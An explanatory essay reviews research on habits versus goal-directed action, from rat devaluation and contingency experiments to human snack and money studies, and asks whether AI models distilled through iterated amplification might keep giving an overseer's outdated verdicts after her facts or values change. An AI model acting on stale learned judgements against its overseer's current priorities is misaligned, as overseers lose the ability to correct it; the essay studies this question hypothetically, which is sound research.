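# Habits and changed goals: why practised behaviour can outlive its reasons, in animals, people and distilled AI models

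## The question, and the ideas it rests on

A habit is an action that a familiar situation triggers, whether or not the person still wants its result. For example, a driver who changed jobs last month sets out for the swimming pool on a free morning. At the junction where she turned left to work for six years, she turns left again, and some minutes later she notices that she is on the road to her old office. The junction still triggers the left turn, although she wants to swim and no longer has any reason to go to that office.

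Psychologists call the junction the stimulus (the thing or situation that comes before the act) and the left turn the response. The outcome is the result the response led to while she was learning it, in this case getting to work. Reinforcement means that a good outcome makes the same stimulus more likely to produce the same response next time. In their review *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Dolan and Dayan (2013) call an action goal-directed when the person both knows what it leads to and wants that result at the moment of choice. On their account, habitual behaviour gets its strength from past reinforcement and no longer depends on what the outcome is worth now.

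On every working day for six years, habit and planning would have sent the driver the same way, so nobody watching could have told which of them produced the turn. On the free morning, they would have sent her different ways. The editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* notes that habits show most convincingly when they conflict with the outcomes a person wants. The standard laboratory test creates such a conflict on purpose, by making an outcome unwanted after training. Even then, Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) point out in *Hierarchical Action Control*, an actor who ignores the change may be confused or forgetful. If the driver had forgotten that she had a new job, her left turn was a sensible plan based on a false belief.

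The word policy comes from reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of how a system can learn to choose actions that bring reward. A policy assigns an action to each situation. The driver's policy, for example, includes turning left at a certain junction. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is also a policy, with a text as the situation and an answer as the action. Its weights and its context determine what it answers. The weights are the numbers inside the network, often billions of them, which training adjusts and which normally stay fixed while people use the model. The context is the text the model reads at the time of use, including the question and any instructions and documents that come with it. Rewriting an instruction takes a minute and can affect the next answer, whereas changing the weights takes more training.

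### Distillation

Many of the judgements people want from AI systems are small and frequent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives as examples whether an email is spam, how urgent a support ticket is on a scale of one to five, and whether a generated reply is safe to display. A large model that reasons at length before each answer is slow and expensive for such work, so engineers look for ways to get its judgements from a faster system.

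Distillation means training a fast model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a process that is slower or needs more computation, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean popularised the term in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted the accuracy of a large network, or of a group of networks, without the computation needed to run it for many users. Their student learns from all the probabilities the teacher assigns, including those for wrong answers. A picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot, and these proportions reflect how the teacher generalises. If the teacher gives answer *a* the probability q(a) and the student gives it p(a), training adjusts the student's weights to reduce −Σ q(a) log p(a), summed over all possible answers, which is smallest when the two sets of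 probabilities agree. On a standard collection of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 with ordinary training, and 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities.

Hinton and his co-authors argue that the knowledge a teacher passes to a student is a mapping from inputs to outputs, which can survive a complete change in the network that carries it. This view works well for pictures of digits, but it leaves a gap for judgements that depend on somebody's priorities, because the sum above includes the teacher's answers but not why the teacher preferred them. The student still learns more than a list of memorised answers. When the researchers left every 3 out of its examples, and then corrected one number that made it too reluctant to answer "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

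Later researchers have applied the same idea to reasoning. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) take the improved answers that a model gives after slow, multi-step methods and train the model to produce them with no intermediate steps, which they call "compiling". (System 1 and System 2 are the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's names for fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking.) A student can also learn the steps. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) compares training on the teacher's whole line of reasoning with training on the final answer alone. The difference matters here because only a student trained on the whole line of reasoning sees reasons alongside answers.

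The teacher may also be given text that the student is not. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, describe methods that show a model a worked solution, a demonstration or some feedback, then use its better-informed predictions to train a version of the same model that lacks the extra text. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) describes work of this kind as distilling information from the context into the model's parameters (its weights). If the extra text is a page of instructions, anyone can delete a line before distillation and get different answers. Afterwards there is no page to edit, and any influence the line had is somewhere in the weights.

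### One round of iterated distillation and amplification

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed using this kind of training for judgements that no person could make unaided. His proposal is usually called *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, after a guest post that summarises it. The scheme aims to train AI systems towards "complex and fuzzy values" while keeping them aligned with the user's interests. The fullest early account is *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018).

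A round starts with a hard question and an overseer, the person whose judgements the model is to reproduce. The overseer asks the model a smaller question that would help, reads the reply and asks another. After several of these, she writes an answer to the original question. This step is called amplification. The overseer should do better with many calls to the model than the model does alone, and the whole scheme depends on this. In the distillation step, the researchers train the model to give the overseer's final answer directly. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a human answering with access to model M, and training pushes M to imitate Amp(M). The next round begins with a better M, so the overseer has better help and produces better answers to imitate.

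OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) illustrates the procedure with the example of defending a computer network. A person who could not manage the whole job can still split it into considering attacks on the servers, considering attacks on the routers, and considering how the two might interact. Copies of the model work on these parts, and the person combines the results. After enough rounds, the model handles the whole task without human help.

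The researchers' experiments were much simpler than that illustration. A hand-coded algorithm stood in for the human, and the tasks were five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points on a graph. The researchers also trained a second model to imitate the overseer's moves, so they did not have to consult the overseer on every question. The amplified system made 3 to 10 calls to each of the two models to produce one answer. Distillation saves computation because the trained model can then answer without that chain of calls.

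In each round, the model learns from a question paired with its final answer, without the smaller questions. Christiano and his co-authors write that the breakdown into parts is "discarded as an artifact of training", and that the model may end up solving the problem in a totally different way. They count this as an advantage, since cutting a problem into pieces is often an inefficient way to solve it.

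But the overseer's reasons show in how she breaks a problem down and combines the results. In the paper's example, she compares two designs for a public transit system. She asks about the usefulness, cost and risks of each, then makes value judgements about how much each benefit counts and which risks are acceptable. The researchers hope that the model will pick up these value judgements as it learns to make the decisions. Perhaps it does, but a model could also learn which designs she prefers without learning enough about her priorities to adjust when they change. The two kinds of model would look alike during training, as habit and planning did on the driver's working days.

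### What would have to change, and what should follow

The question is whether the judgements that training has put into a fast model change when the reasons for them change. Suppose the overseer would now decide some cases differently. A responsive model changes its answers in those cases and leaves the others alone. An unresponsive model gives stale verdicts, which were right under the overseer's earlier values or facts but are wrong under the current ones. Further training on fresh answers should remove these in time, so the question matters most before anyone retrains the model. The question also assumes that the model has information about the change, for instance from a sentence in its context. Without that information, it would fail out of ignorance, as a human deputy would, and a new instruction might fix the problem.

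Reasons can change in three ways, and a model might handle one well and another badly. Suppose an overseer is comparing transit designs, and the model has learned from her to prefer a rail tunnel to a network of new bus lanes.

The facts may change while the overseer's goals stay the same. For example, a geological survey might double the tunnel's estimated cost, so that the tunnel no longer gives her what she wants at a price she would pay.

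Her values may change while the facts stay the same. She comes to care less about average journey times and more about people in the outer districts, whom the buses would serve better. The driver is in the same situation, because the left turn still leads to the old office but she no longer wants to go there.

The third possibility is a change in which action produces which result. For a model that gives verdicts, the verdict is the action. Suppose "recommend" used to send a design to a committee for review, but under a new procedure it releases the money. The overseer's opinion of a promising but doubtful design hasn't changed, but she would no longer recommend it, because she thinks it deserves review but not funding. *Studying human habit formation through motor sequence learning* mentions a similar change for people who switch from a manual to an automatic car and find that the old links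 between stimulus and response persist. They want to slow down as much as ever, but they still reach for the clutch with their left foot.

Psychologists already use two of these changes to define goal-directed action. Balleine and Dezfouli call an action goal-directed when it is sensitive to changes in what it causes and in what those consequences are worth. Their definition does not list facts about the case at hand separately, probably because a rat pressing a lever for food has little to consider beyond what the lever does and how good the food is. A model that compares transit designs has many more facts to consider, and an overseer who trusts its verdicts needs it to respond to all three kinds of change. CeSIA's *Iterated Amplification*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, accordingly gives as one limit of Christiano's scheme that the distilled model has to behave as the overseer would.

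It is a hypothesis that a distilled judgement resembles a habit. Researchers have made similar comparisons in passing. *ThinkSum* (2022), for example, likens the way larger language models answer at once problems that smaller ones must work through in steps to the way slow reasoning turns into intuition in people. The analogy is about speed, and the paper doesn't test it. Whether the fast judgement still follows the reasons behind it is a separate question.

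The comparison between the driver and a distilled model may fail in two ways, one suggesting that the model would adjust less easily than she does and the other more easily. The driver worked out her route in her first weeks at the old job, and it became a habit through repetition. This is the order Dolan and Dayan describe, in which behaviour starts out goal-directed and becomes habitual through long experience. A distilled model may never have gone through the deliberate stage, since the overseer did the weighing and the model received the result. When the driver notices she is on the wrong road, she can fall back on knowing where she wants to be, but it is not obvious what the model would fall back on. On the other hand, the model reads its context afresh for every question, so a sentence there about the overseer's new priorities could change its verdict at once, whereas the driver sees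 nothing at the junction to remind her of her plans for the morning.

The human side of the comparison is not settled either. *Bad habits–good goals?* reports that habits are difficult to induce in people in the laboratory. It also places responses on a continuum between habit and goal-directed control, so a model might well adjust only partly to a changed goal. The experiments on animals and people have to come first, because if practice does not make them insensitive to a changed goal, the hypothesis no longer has a pattern to look for in a machine.

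## Goal-directed and habitual action, and the test that separates them

An observer can't tell why a rat presses a lever for food just by watching it, any more than they can tell why the driver turns left on a working day. The rat may press because it expects a pellet and wants one, or because the sight of the lever triggers a movement that has often been rewarded with pellets. Most of what psychologists know about distinguishing these two causes comes from experiments on rats.

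Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, describe the two conditions for goal-directed action, knowing what the action leads to and wanting that result now, as a belief and a desire. They take this formulation from a 1994 article by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. The claim is that a rat has stored what the lever does, that it sets some value on the pellet now, and that the two together determine whether it presses, even if it cannot put either into words.

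If either condition stops holding, a goal-directed action should stop too, whereas a habit carries on. The driver on her free morning has lost the desire. A person who flicks a light switch when she knows the bulb has blown has lost the belief that the switch will give her light. Researchers test the first case with outcome devaluation, which makes an animal stop wanting the outcome, and the second with contingency degradation, which stops the action from causing the outcome.

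### The devaluation experiment

For much of the twentieth century, many psychologists doubted that animals met either condition. Edward Thorndike's Law of Effect (1911) explained trained behaviour by reinforcement alone. On that view, a trained rat presses the lever when it sees it, without knowing what pressing is for. Three studies published between 1974 and 1980 were the first to test this by devaluing the food, and they seemed to support Thorndike because the rats kept pressing.

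Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, got a different result. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet, either sugar or grain, and received the other kind whether or not they pressed. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated within each session. Every rat therefore knew both foods from the same chamber but had earned only one by pressing.

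The researchers then took the lever away. They let the rats eat one of the foods and then made them ill with an injection of lithium chloride, until the rats would no longer eat it. For the experimental group this was the food they had earned, and for the control group it was the free food. The lever had to be absent because if a rat had pressed it, eaten and then felt sick, the sickness could have punished the pressing directly, and even a rat with no idea what the lever produced would have slowed down. The control group was needed because illness might make any rat sluggish or wary of the chamber. This would affect both groups alike, so a difference between them had to come from the connection between the lever and one particular food.

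Finally, the researchers returned the lever but gave no food. This is called an extinction test, and withholding the food keeps the rats from learning anything new about it while the researchers measure what they already know. Rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free food. The first group had never pressed the lever and received a pellet they found disgusting, so they had to combine two facts they had learned separately, that pressing brought this pellet and that this pellet was now disgusting.

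The groups could also have differed because one aversion was stronger than the other. Adams and Dickinson checked this with a reacquisition test, in which the rats could earn food again, and confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

The alternative explanation is that the rat relies on a cached value, a stored estimate of how good an action is, kept without a record of which outcome made it good. The rat would have a high estimate for pressing the lever, and nothing that happened while the lever was missing could have lowered it. Only pressing again and getting the bad food could do that. The two explanations therefore agree about some situations but make different predictions for the extinction test.

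| Situation after the earned food has become disgusting | Rat knows which food the lever brings | Rat has only a cached value for pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Food offered with no lever | Refuses it | Refuses it |
| Lever present, no food (extinction test) | Presses less than the control group | Presses as much as the control group |
| Lever present, food delivered again | Presses less than the control group | Starts at the control group's rate, then slows down |

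The rats in the 1981 experiment behaved as predicted in the middle column, so the study became the standard evidence that rats can act to achieve a goal.

### Overtraining

Adams then asked whether practice would turn goal-directed pressing into a habit. In a study published in 1982, he let rats earn either 100 or 500 pellets, one for every press, and then gave half of each group an aversion to the pellets. In the extinction test, the rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed significantly less if they had the aversion. The rats that had earned 500 pressed at much the same rate with or without it, as expected of a habit. When pellets became available again, every group with the aversion pressed less than its controls, so the overtrained rats did dislike the food.

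This result is the basis for the common claim that practice turns actions into habits. Adams's other experiments in the same study make it harder to say what counts as practice. He separated the number of presses from the number of pellets by rewarding, on average, only one press in nine, so that rats pressed about 500 times for 100 pellets. Rats that did this over two days still responded to the devaluation, but rats that did it over ten days did not. Both groups had pressed equally often and earned the same number of pellets, so the spacing of the sessions made the difference.

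He also compared rats that earned 100 pellets with rats that earned 500, and added a group that practised only as much as the 100-pellet rats but had nine extra sessions in which pellets arrived free and the levers were absent. The 100-pellet rats remained sensitive to devaluation, and the 500-pellet rats were insensitive, as before. The free-pellet group was also insensitive, although it had pressed no more than the 100-pellet rats, so repetition of the movement cannot explain its insensitivity.

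Dickinson proposed in 1985 that such experiences weaken the animal's knowledge that its action causes the outcome. A rat that has received hundreds of pellets with no lever present has good reason to doubt that pellets depend on pressing. On this account, some rats are insensitive because this belief has weakened, and they need not have a strong habit.

### When the action stops causing the outcome

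Contingency degradation tests the belief condition. Balleine, in *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, describes it using the chance of the outcome when the animal acts and the chance when it does not. At first, the rat gets food only by pressing the lever. The researcher then adds free food until the two chances are equal. Pressing still produces food as often as before, but the rat would get food just as often without pressing, so an animal that knows what its action causes should stop.

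In 1980, Hammond ran this test on rats. He gave the first press in each second a fixed chance of producing food and varied the chance of free food at the end of any second without a press. When the two chances were equal, the rats did not keep up the pressing they had learned.

Perez and Dickinson point out a difficulty with this. Eating free food takes time, which by itself reduces pressing. Balleine and Dickinson (1998) avoided this problem by varying the kind of free food. Their rats earned one food with a 5% chance per press, and then free food began to arrive with a 5% chance in every second without a press. Some rats received the food they had been earning, and others received a different one. Those that received the same food pressed less, although free food arrived at the same rate for both groups. Pressing no longer gained them anything, whereas it still brought the other rats more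 of a food they could not get any other way.

A harsher version is the omission schedule, in which acting delays or prevents the outcome. Dickinson, Squire, Varga and Smith (1998) trained rats on two levers that both produced pellets. Some rats earned 120 pellets on each lever and others 360. Then a sugar solution began to arrive at random, every 30 seconds on average, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. Both levers still produced pellets. Rats with less training cut back on the lever that delayed the sugar, whereas rats with more training pressed both levers at similar rates, so they received less sugar.

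These tests differ from the extinction test after devaluation because food still arrives and the rat has to learn the new relationship during the test. A rat may therefore fail because it is slow to notice the change, and a rat that knows nothing about outcomes may eventually adjust because its rewards have changed. Agreement between the two kinds of test is stronger evidence of habit than either result alone.

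### Finding out that the food is no longer worth having

A rat may know what a lever does, no longer have any use for the food, and still press. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, by Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, confirmed an earlier finding about rats that are trained while hungry and then fed their fill of ordinary food before the test. Reducing their hunger has no detectable effect on how much they press in extinction, when pressing no longer produces pellets, unless they have already eaten the pellets while well fed.

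Dickinson and Balleine set out this idea, which they call incentive learning, in their 1994 article *Motivational control of goal directed action*. A bodily state changes the value an animal places on an outcome it has worked for only after the animal has experienced the outcome in that state and learned its value. Something similar may be true of a person who keeps buying coffee for days after an illness and finds out only at the first sip that she no longer likes it.

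Illness works in the same way, at least for lever pressing. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) summarises a series of experiments in which thirsty rats pressed for a sugar solution in a single session and then fell ill once. That one pairing should have been enough to reduce pressing if the illness had turned the sugar into a warning sign, but not if the rats first had to taste the sugar again to discover that it was now unpleasant. Only rats that had tasted the sugar again after the illness pressed less in the extinction test.

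Robert Rescorla then reported results that contradicted this in 1992 and 1994. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another, and fell ill once after one of the foods. They did less of the action that had produced that food, without ever tasting it again. The 2005 study suggested that the apparatus explained the difference. In Balleine and Dickinson's chambers, rats had to push a flap to reach the food, and they had always pushed it less straight after illness. Rescorla's chambers had no flap. Perhaps an action close to the food changes as soon as the food loses its value, while an action further away changes only after the rat tastes the food again.

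To test this, Balleine and colleagues taught 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse. After 15 sessions with water as the reward, the rats had one session with sugar solution instead. Eight rats fell ill straight afterwards and developed an aversion to the sugar, while the other eight fell ill six hours later and did not. In the extinction test the next day, the two groups performed the first action equally often, but the rats with the aversion performed the second action less. In a second experiment, all the rats had the aversion, and half of them tasted the sugar again before the test. Tasting it again reduced the first action but had no effect on the second.

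An animal can meet every requirement for goal-directed action and still seem habitual in a devaluation test, because its desire for the food has not caught up with the food's lower value. Experimenters who want to show habit have to rule this out by giving the animal enough experience of the devalued food, and it is hard to know in advance how much is enough. In the earlier experiments of a series by Dickinson and colleagues, overtrained rats did not reliably respond to reduced hunger, but they did in the last one, when they had more experience of the pellets while well fed.

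### What keeps animals sensitive

The failed studies of the 1970s had all used interval schedules, on which food becomes available after some time has passed and the next press collects it. Perez and Dickinson compare this to nectar, which a flower replaces only gradually. In their successful experiment, Adams and Dickinson used a ratio schedule, which gives each press the same chance of producing food, however long the rat has waited.

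On a ratio schedule, food arrives at the rate Y = nB, where B is the number of presses a minute and n is the chance that a press produces a pellet. If one press in ten produces a pellet, a rat that goes from 20 presses a minute to 40 goes from two pellets a minute to four. Researchers still debate the exact formula for interval schedules, but a common one is Y = B / (tB + a), where t is the average wait and a depends on the experiment. If, for illustration, t is one minute and a is 1, the same increase in pressing raises the rate only from about 0.95 pellets a minute to about 0.98, a change the rat would hardly notice.

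Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) tested whether this relationship or something simpler was responsible. In one comparison, they matched each ratio-trained rat to an interval-trained rat so that a press had the same chance of earning a pellet for both. In another, they matched the number of pellets per minute. In both, the ratio-trained rats responded to devaluation and the interval-trained rats did not. After some initial lever training, the rats had only two sessions on these schedules, with 30 rewards in each. The interval-trained rats therefore became insensitive after far less training than Adams's 500-pellet rats had, and could hardly be called overtrained.

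Perez and Dickinson explain this by supposing that an animal tracks how closely its rates of pressing and reward rise and fall together. In their simulations, a rat remembers the last 20 periods of 20 seconds and computes the correlation between presses and pellets across them. The stronger the correlation, the stronger its belief that pressing causes food. Interval schedules give low correlations, which fits the 1983 result. The same idea might explain overtraining, since a rat that has settled into a steady rhythm no longer varies its pressing enough to detect its effect. It also fits experiments in which delaying the food by 20 seconds made rats insensitive to devaluation. But Perez and Dickinson fitted the model to known results, which is weaker support than a successful prediction would be.

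Having a choice between outcomes also keeps behaviour sensitive to devaluation. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019), a review, describes an experiment by Colwill and Rescorla (1985) in which rats learned two actions that earned two different foods. After extensive training, an aversion to one food reduced the action that had earned it but not the other. In another experiment, rats had moderate practice on one response and extensive practice on another for the same reward, while a third response earned something else. Devaluing the shared reward reduced both practised responses equally. Three years later, the same researchers reported more sensitivity after overtraining than after moderate training, the opposite of what Adams had found.

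Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) gave one group of rats a choice between two levers, one for grain pellets and one for a sugar solution, both on interval schedules of the kind that usually makes rats insensitive to devaluation. A comparison group had one lever on the same schedule and received the other food free at the same rate. Devaluing a food reduced the matching response in the rats trained with a choice, even when the test offered only one lever. The rats trained on a single lever pressed as much for a food they now disliked as for one they still wanted. Perhaps a rat that moves between two levers keeps changing its rate of pressing on each, and so keeps experiencing how its pressing affects the food it gets.

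Changes in the surroundings or the reward also matter. Balleine names the place of training as the main stimulus that an overtrained action becomes tied to. If so, moving the animal should weaken the habit without affecting what it knows about the food. Some rats also remained sensitive after long training when researchers changed the schedule or size of the reward once performance had settled.

The clearest recent case of practice failing to produce habit comes from *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (Smeets, Minnaard and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained 47 rats to press a lever on a ratio schedule that delivered alcohol after three presses on average, in 30-minute sessions four days a week. After 50 sessions, and again after at least 100, they let the rats drink alcohol freely for 45 minutes to satisfy their appetite for it, then counted presses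 in a ten-minute extinction test. On comparison days, the rats drank weak sugar water before the test instead.

Drinking alcohol beforehand greatly reduced pressing, by about as much after 100 sessions (nearly six months at four a week) as after 50. The effect was much the same when the rats drank alcohol at half the strength, which is evidence against the possibility that drunkenness slowed them. It also held when plain water replaced the sugar water. Other groups have reported habitual seeking of alcohol, cocaine and nicotine after prolonged training, and Smeets and colleagues suggest that differences in the signals accompanying the reward may explain the conflict. The ratio schedule may matter too.

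Together, these experiments give little support to the idea that an action becomes a habit after a certain number of repetitions. An action becomes insensitive under particular conditions, including steady performance, a single outcome, and a reward that hardly depends on how often the animal acts. Practice helps bring these conditions about, but an animal can practise for months without meeting them.

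### Knowledge lost, or knowledge bypassed

An overtrained rat that presses a lever for spoiled food might have forgotten what the lever brings, or it might still know but press because something else now controls the action. It is hard to tell which from behaviour alone, so researchers studied the brain.

Damage to some brain areas makes rats insensitive to devaluation without any overtraining. Killcross and Coutureau (2003) studied two neighbouring parts of the rat's prefrontal cortex, the prelimbic and the infralimbic. Rats with prelimbic damage ignored devaluation even after limited training. Rats with infralimbic damage still adjusted their pressing to the value of the food after extended training, when healthy rats did not.

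The infralimbic damage in that study came before training, so those rats may never have formed the habit. In another, more telling experiment from the same year, Coutureau and Killcross trained healthy rats until their pressing was insensitive to the value of the food, and only then inactivated the infralimbic cortex. The rats became sensitive to the food's value again. Inactivating the cortex cannot teach a rat which food a lever produces, so that knowledge must have survived overtraining without controlling the behaviour.

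Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2006) ran a similar experiment on the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that habits depend on. Their rats pressed a lever for ten days and were then moved to an omission schedule, where pressing delayed the food. Rats with this region inactivated adapted better than the controls, which kept pressing. Because an omission schedule requires new learning, this result shows that such rats can learn about consequences again, but it is weaker evidence that their old knowledge had survived.

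Balleine takes findings like these to mean that the two kinds of control are always active and compete for the behaviour. Inactivating the dorsomedial striatum, which goal-directed action depends on, immediately makes an action habitual, while inactivating the dorsolateral striatum makes it goal-directed just as quickly. He also notes that overtrained rats quickly change their behaviour when pressing a lever produces something unpleasant. Rats with a damaged or inactivated dorsomedial striatum adjust much more slowly, which suggests that the healthy rats are falling back on goal-directed control, and that punishment isn't just weakening the link between lever and pressing.

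These results are hard to reconcile with Dickinson's account if it says that overtraining erases the belief that pressing causes food. They are compatible with a weaker version, in which the belief fades but enough of it remains to guide the rat once the habit no longer controls its behaviour. They also do not establish whether the belief survives in rats that became insensitive in another way, such as Adams's rats given nine sessions of free food.

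The difference between losing a goal and bypassing it also matters for distilled models. If a model had learned something of its overseer's priorities, the right prompt might get it to use those priorities to reconsider an outdated verdict. That wouldn't be possible if it had learned only her verdicts.

### Inferring habit from an absence of change

In the devaluation test, pressing counts as goal-directed if it drops after the outcome is devalued, and as habitual if it doesn't. But an animal may keep pressing as before either because its knowledge of the outcome is weak or because its stimulus–response link is so strong that the knowledge makes little difference.

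Smeets and colleagues measure sensitivity to devaluation with the index (N − D) / (N + D), where N is the number of presses when the animal still wants the outcome and D is the number after devaluation. An index of zero means no sensitivity. In Perez and Dickinson's theory, the influences of the stimulus and of the animal's knowledge of the outcome add together. If one rat makes 10 presses because of the stimulus and 1 more because of its faint knowledge of the food, it presses 11 times when it wants the food and 10 times after devaluation. If another rat makes 50 presses because of the stimulus and 5 more because of its much better knowledge, it presses 55 times and 50 times. The index is about 0.05 for both. The second rat presses more overall, but hunger or a more generous schedule could also cause that.

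Small differences are also easy to miss. A group of eight animals with an average index of 0.05 would usually give a statistically non-significant result, which researchers could report as evidence of habit when they only had too few animals to tell. The 2019 review treats the distinction as gradual, so an action counts as habitual to the extent that it is more closely associated with a situation than with the presence of a wanted outcome.

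The devaluation may also be incomplete. In Colwill and Rescorla's work, rats often kept pressing a lever a little for a food that had made them ill, and some researchers took this as a sign of habit. The review advises caution, because the rats may have had a reason to press. They may still have liked the food slightly, or they may have been testing whether the lever had stopped working for good.

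Another finding in the review is harder to fit into the usual pair of explanations. Holland (2004) taught hungry rats that one signal predicted sugar and another predicted food pellets. Separately, the rats learned that pulling a chain produced one of these foods and pressing a lever produced the other. When a signal came on during an extinction test, the rats did more of the action that had produced the matching food. Holland then made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods. They worked less for that food in general, but its signal still increased the matching action as much as before.

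A simple stimulus–response habit cannot explain this boost, because the rats had never performed the action while the signal was present before the test. They must have connected the two through the food. Their behaviour depended on knowing which outcome the action brought, but not on whether they still wanted that outcome, so a researcher who looked only for insensitivity to value would have mistaken it for a habit.

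For these reasons, the review argues that a good test of habit should check both that the action does not depend on the value of its outcome and that it does depend on the situation in which the animal learned it. Few of the lever-press experiments above checked both. Adams found that spoiling the food did not change how much his overtrained rats pressed, but he did not test whether moving them to a different chamber would.

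## Whether practice makes human behaviour insensitive to its goals

Adams overtrained rats and then made their food disgusting. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty tried a gentler version with people. Thirty-one volunteers lay in a brain scanner and pressed keys for M&Ms and Fritos (salted corn chips). A pattern on the screen showed which snack was available, and pressing earned it on an interval schedule, the kind that tends to make rats insensitive to devaluation. Sixteen people practised on a single day and fifteen on three days in a row. Each then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed and went back to the keys for an extinction test. Those who had practised for one day pressed less for the snack they had just filled up on, while those who had practised for three days kept pressing for it.

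The scans also showed that activity in the posterior putamen rose with practice. This region is roughly the human counterpart of the rat's dorsolateral striatum, on which habits depend. Nine years later, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) reported in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that this study was still the only published experiment in which extra practice had made people less sensitive to devaluation. They had tried five times to produce the same effect and failed each time.

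### Attempts to repeat the result

The original effect was so large that 16 people in total should have been enough to detect it again, and De Wit and her co-authors tested at least 24 in every group.

In their first two experiments, people pressed a foot pedal after a warning signal to cancel an electric shock to one wrist or an unpleasant noise in one ear. The researchers then disconnected one electrode or removed one earpiece, so one signal no longer predicted a shock or noise. The third experiment used the slips-of-action task, in which pictures follow each other quickly and people try to respond only to those that still lead to something of value. The prizes were coins, some of which lost their value in a "stock market crash". The last two experiments, in New York and Amsterdam, closely followed Tricomi's procedure but without a scanner.

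| Experiment | People | Practice compared | How the outcome lost its value | Bayes factor for "extra practice made no difference" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Disconnected electrode | 1.8 |
| Noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Removed earpiece | 0.7 |
| Coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal, in the same people | Instruction that some coins now cost points | 4.0 |
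| Snacks, New York | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses, over one or three days | Eating to fullness | 4.0 |
| Snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses, over one or three days | Eating to fullness | 3.7 |

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if extra practice did not change the effect of devaluation than if it did. A value near 1 favours neither possibility, and the researchers describe values around 4 as moderate evidence of no change. In all five experiments, people responded less for the outcome that had lost its value. Those who had learned to avoid shocks, for instance, cut their responses to the harmless signal by 74% and their responses to the other signal by 2%.

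Only the noise experiment gave some evidence for an effect of practice. The groups with 4 and 48 trials differed significantly, but the group with 96 trials did not differ significantly from either, which is odd if habits grow with repetition. In New York, people with one day of practice slowed their pressing for the unwanted snack by 0.24 presses a second, and people with three days by 0.40.

De Wit and colleagues suggest that Tricomi's group may have got a different result because a noisy and perhaps stressful scanner left people with less capacity for goal-directed control. They also learned from Tricomi that the instructions differed. Her team had told people only on the first day that they need not keep pressing for a snack they no longer wanted. The one-day group heard this on the day of the test, but the three-day group had heard it two days earlier, so part of the original effect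 may have come from people forgetting what they had been told. De Wit and colleagues repeated the instruction every day, although they suspect that the detail is minor.

In Amsterdam, people with three days of practice agreed more strongly than the others that they had pressed without having to consciously remember to, yet they gave up the unwanted snack just as readily. Apparently, an action can come to feel automatic while the person still adjusts it to what she wants. Three days may also be too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form an everyday habit, with a range from 18 to 254.

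### A habit within a day, or a snack still wanted

Two more teams repeated the snack experiment. Eva Pool and colleagues ran it in several laboratories (2022), and Rani Gera and colleagues ran it inside a scanner (2023) to test whether scanning had made the difference. Neither team found that three days of practice reduced sensitivity more than one day did.

Both teams nevertheless concluded that the task produces habits. They used cluster analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar scores, and found that most participants had hardly changed their pressing after eating their fill, whether they had practised for one day or three. They thought one day of practice had already made most people habitual, so two more days made little difference. Pool's team had not planned this analysis in advance. They also reported that people under more emotional stress were more likely to be insensitive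 to devaluation.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that these people were still pursuing a snack they wanted. Participants knew they would not have to eat what they earned during the test. Some may have pressed to get food for later, because they thought the aim was a high score, or out of boredom. Others may have stopped eating early to avoid looking greedy. In all these cases pressing would have been goal-directed, much as it may be when a rat presses for food it would no longer enjoy because it has not yet tasted that food while well fed.

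Earlier research makes this plausible. In an experiment by Hogarth and Chase, smokers who had just smoked as much as they wanted kept working for cigarettes, apparently because they expected to want them again. Schwabe and Wolf had reported that stress makes people keep working for a food after they have eaten their fill of it. When Buabang and colleagues repeated that experiment but made the food taste bad, both stressed and unstressed people refused it.

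The Málaga researchers therefore replaced snacks with money. They tested 123 students and excluded 16 who had not learned which pattern led to which prize. Of the remaining 107 students, 55 completed two blocks of practice on one day and 52 completed twelve blocks over three days. Pressing the right key earned pictures of gold bars and diamonds, each of which added the same amount to a payment of up to 15 euros. Then a message announced a crisis in which one of the two prizes would reduce the student's money, so there was no longer any reason to collect that prize.

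Extra practice again made no significant difference to how much people cut back. That null result is weak on its own, since the Bayes factor in its favour was only 1.6. The more informative finding concerns the people who failed to adjust. To identify them, the researchers used the same index as Pool's team:

(V after − V before) − (D after − D before)

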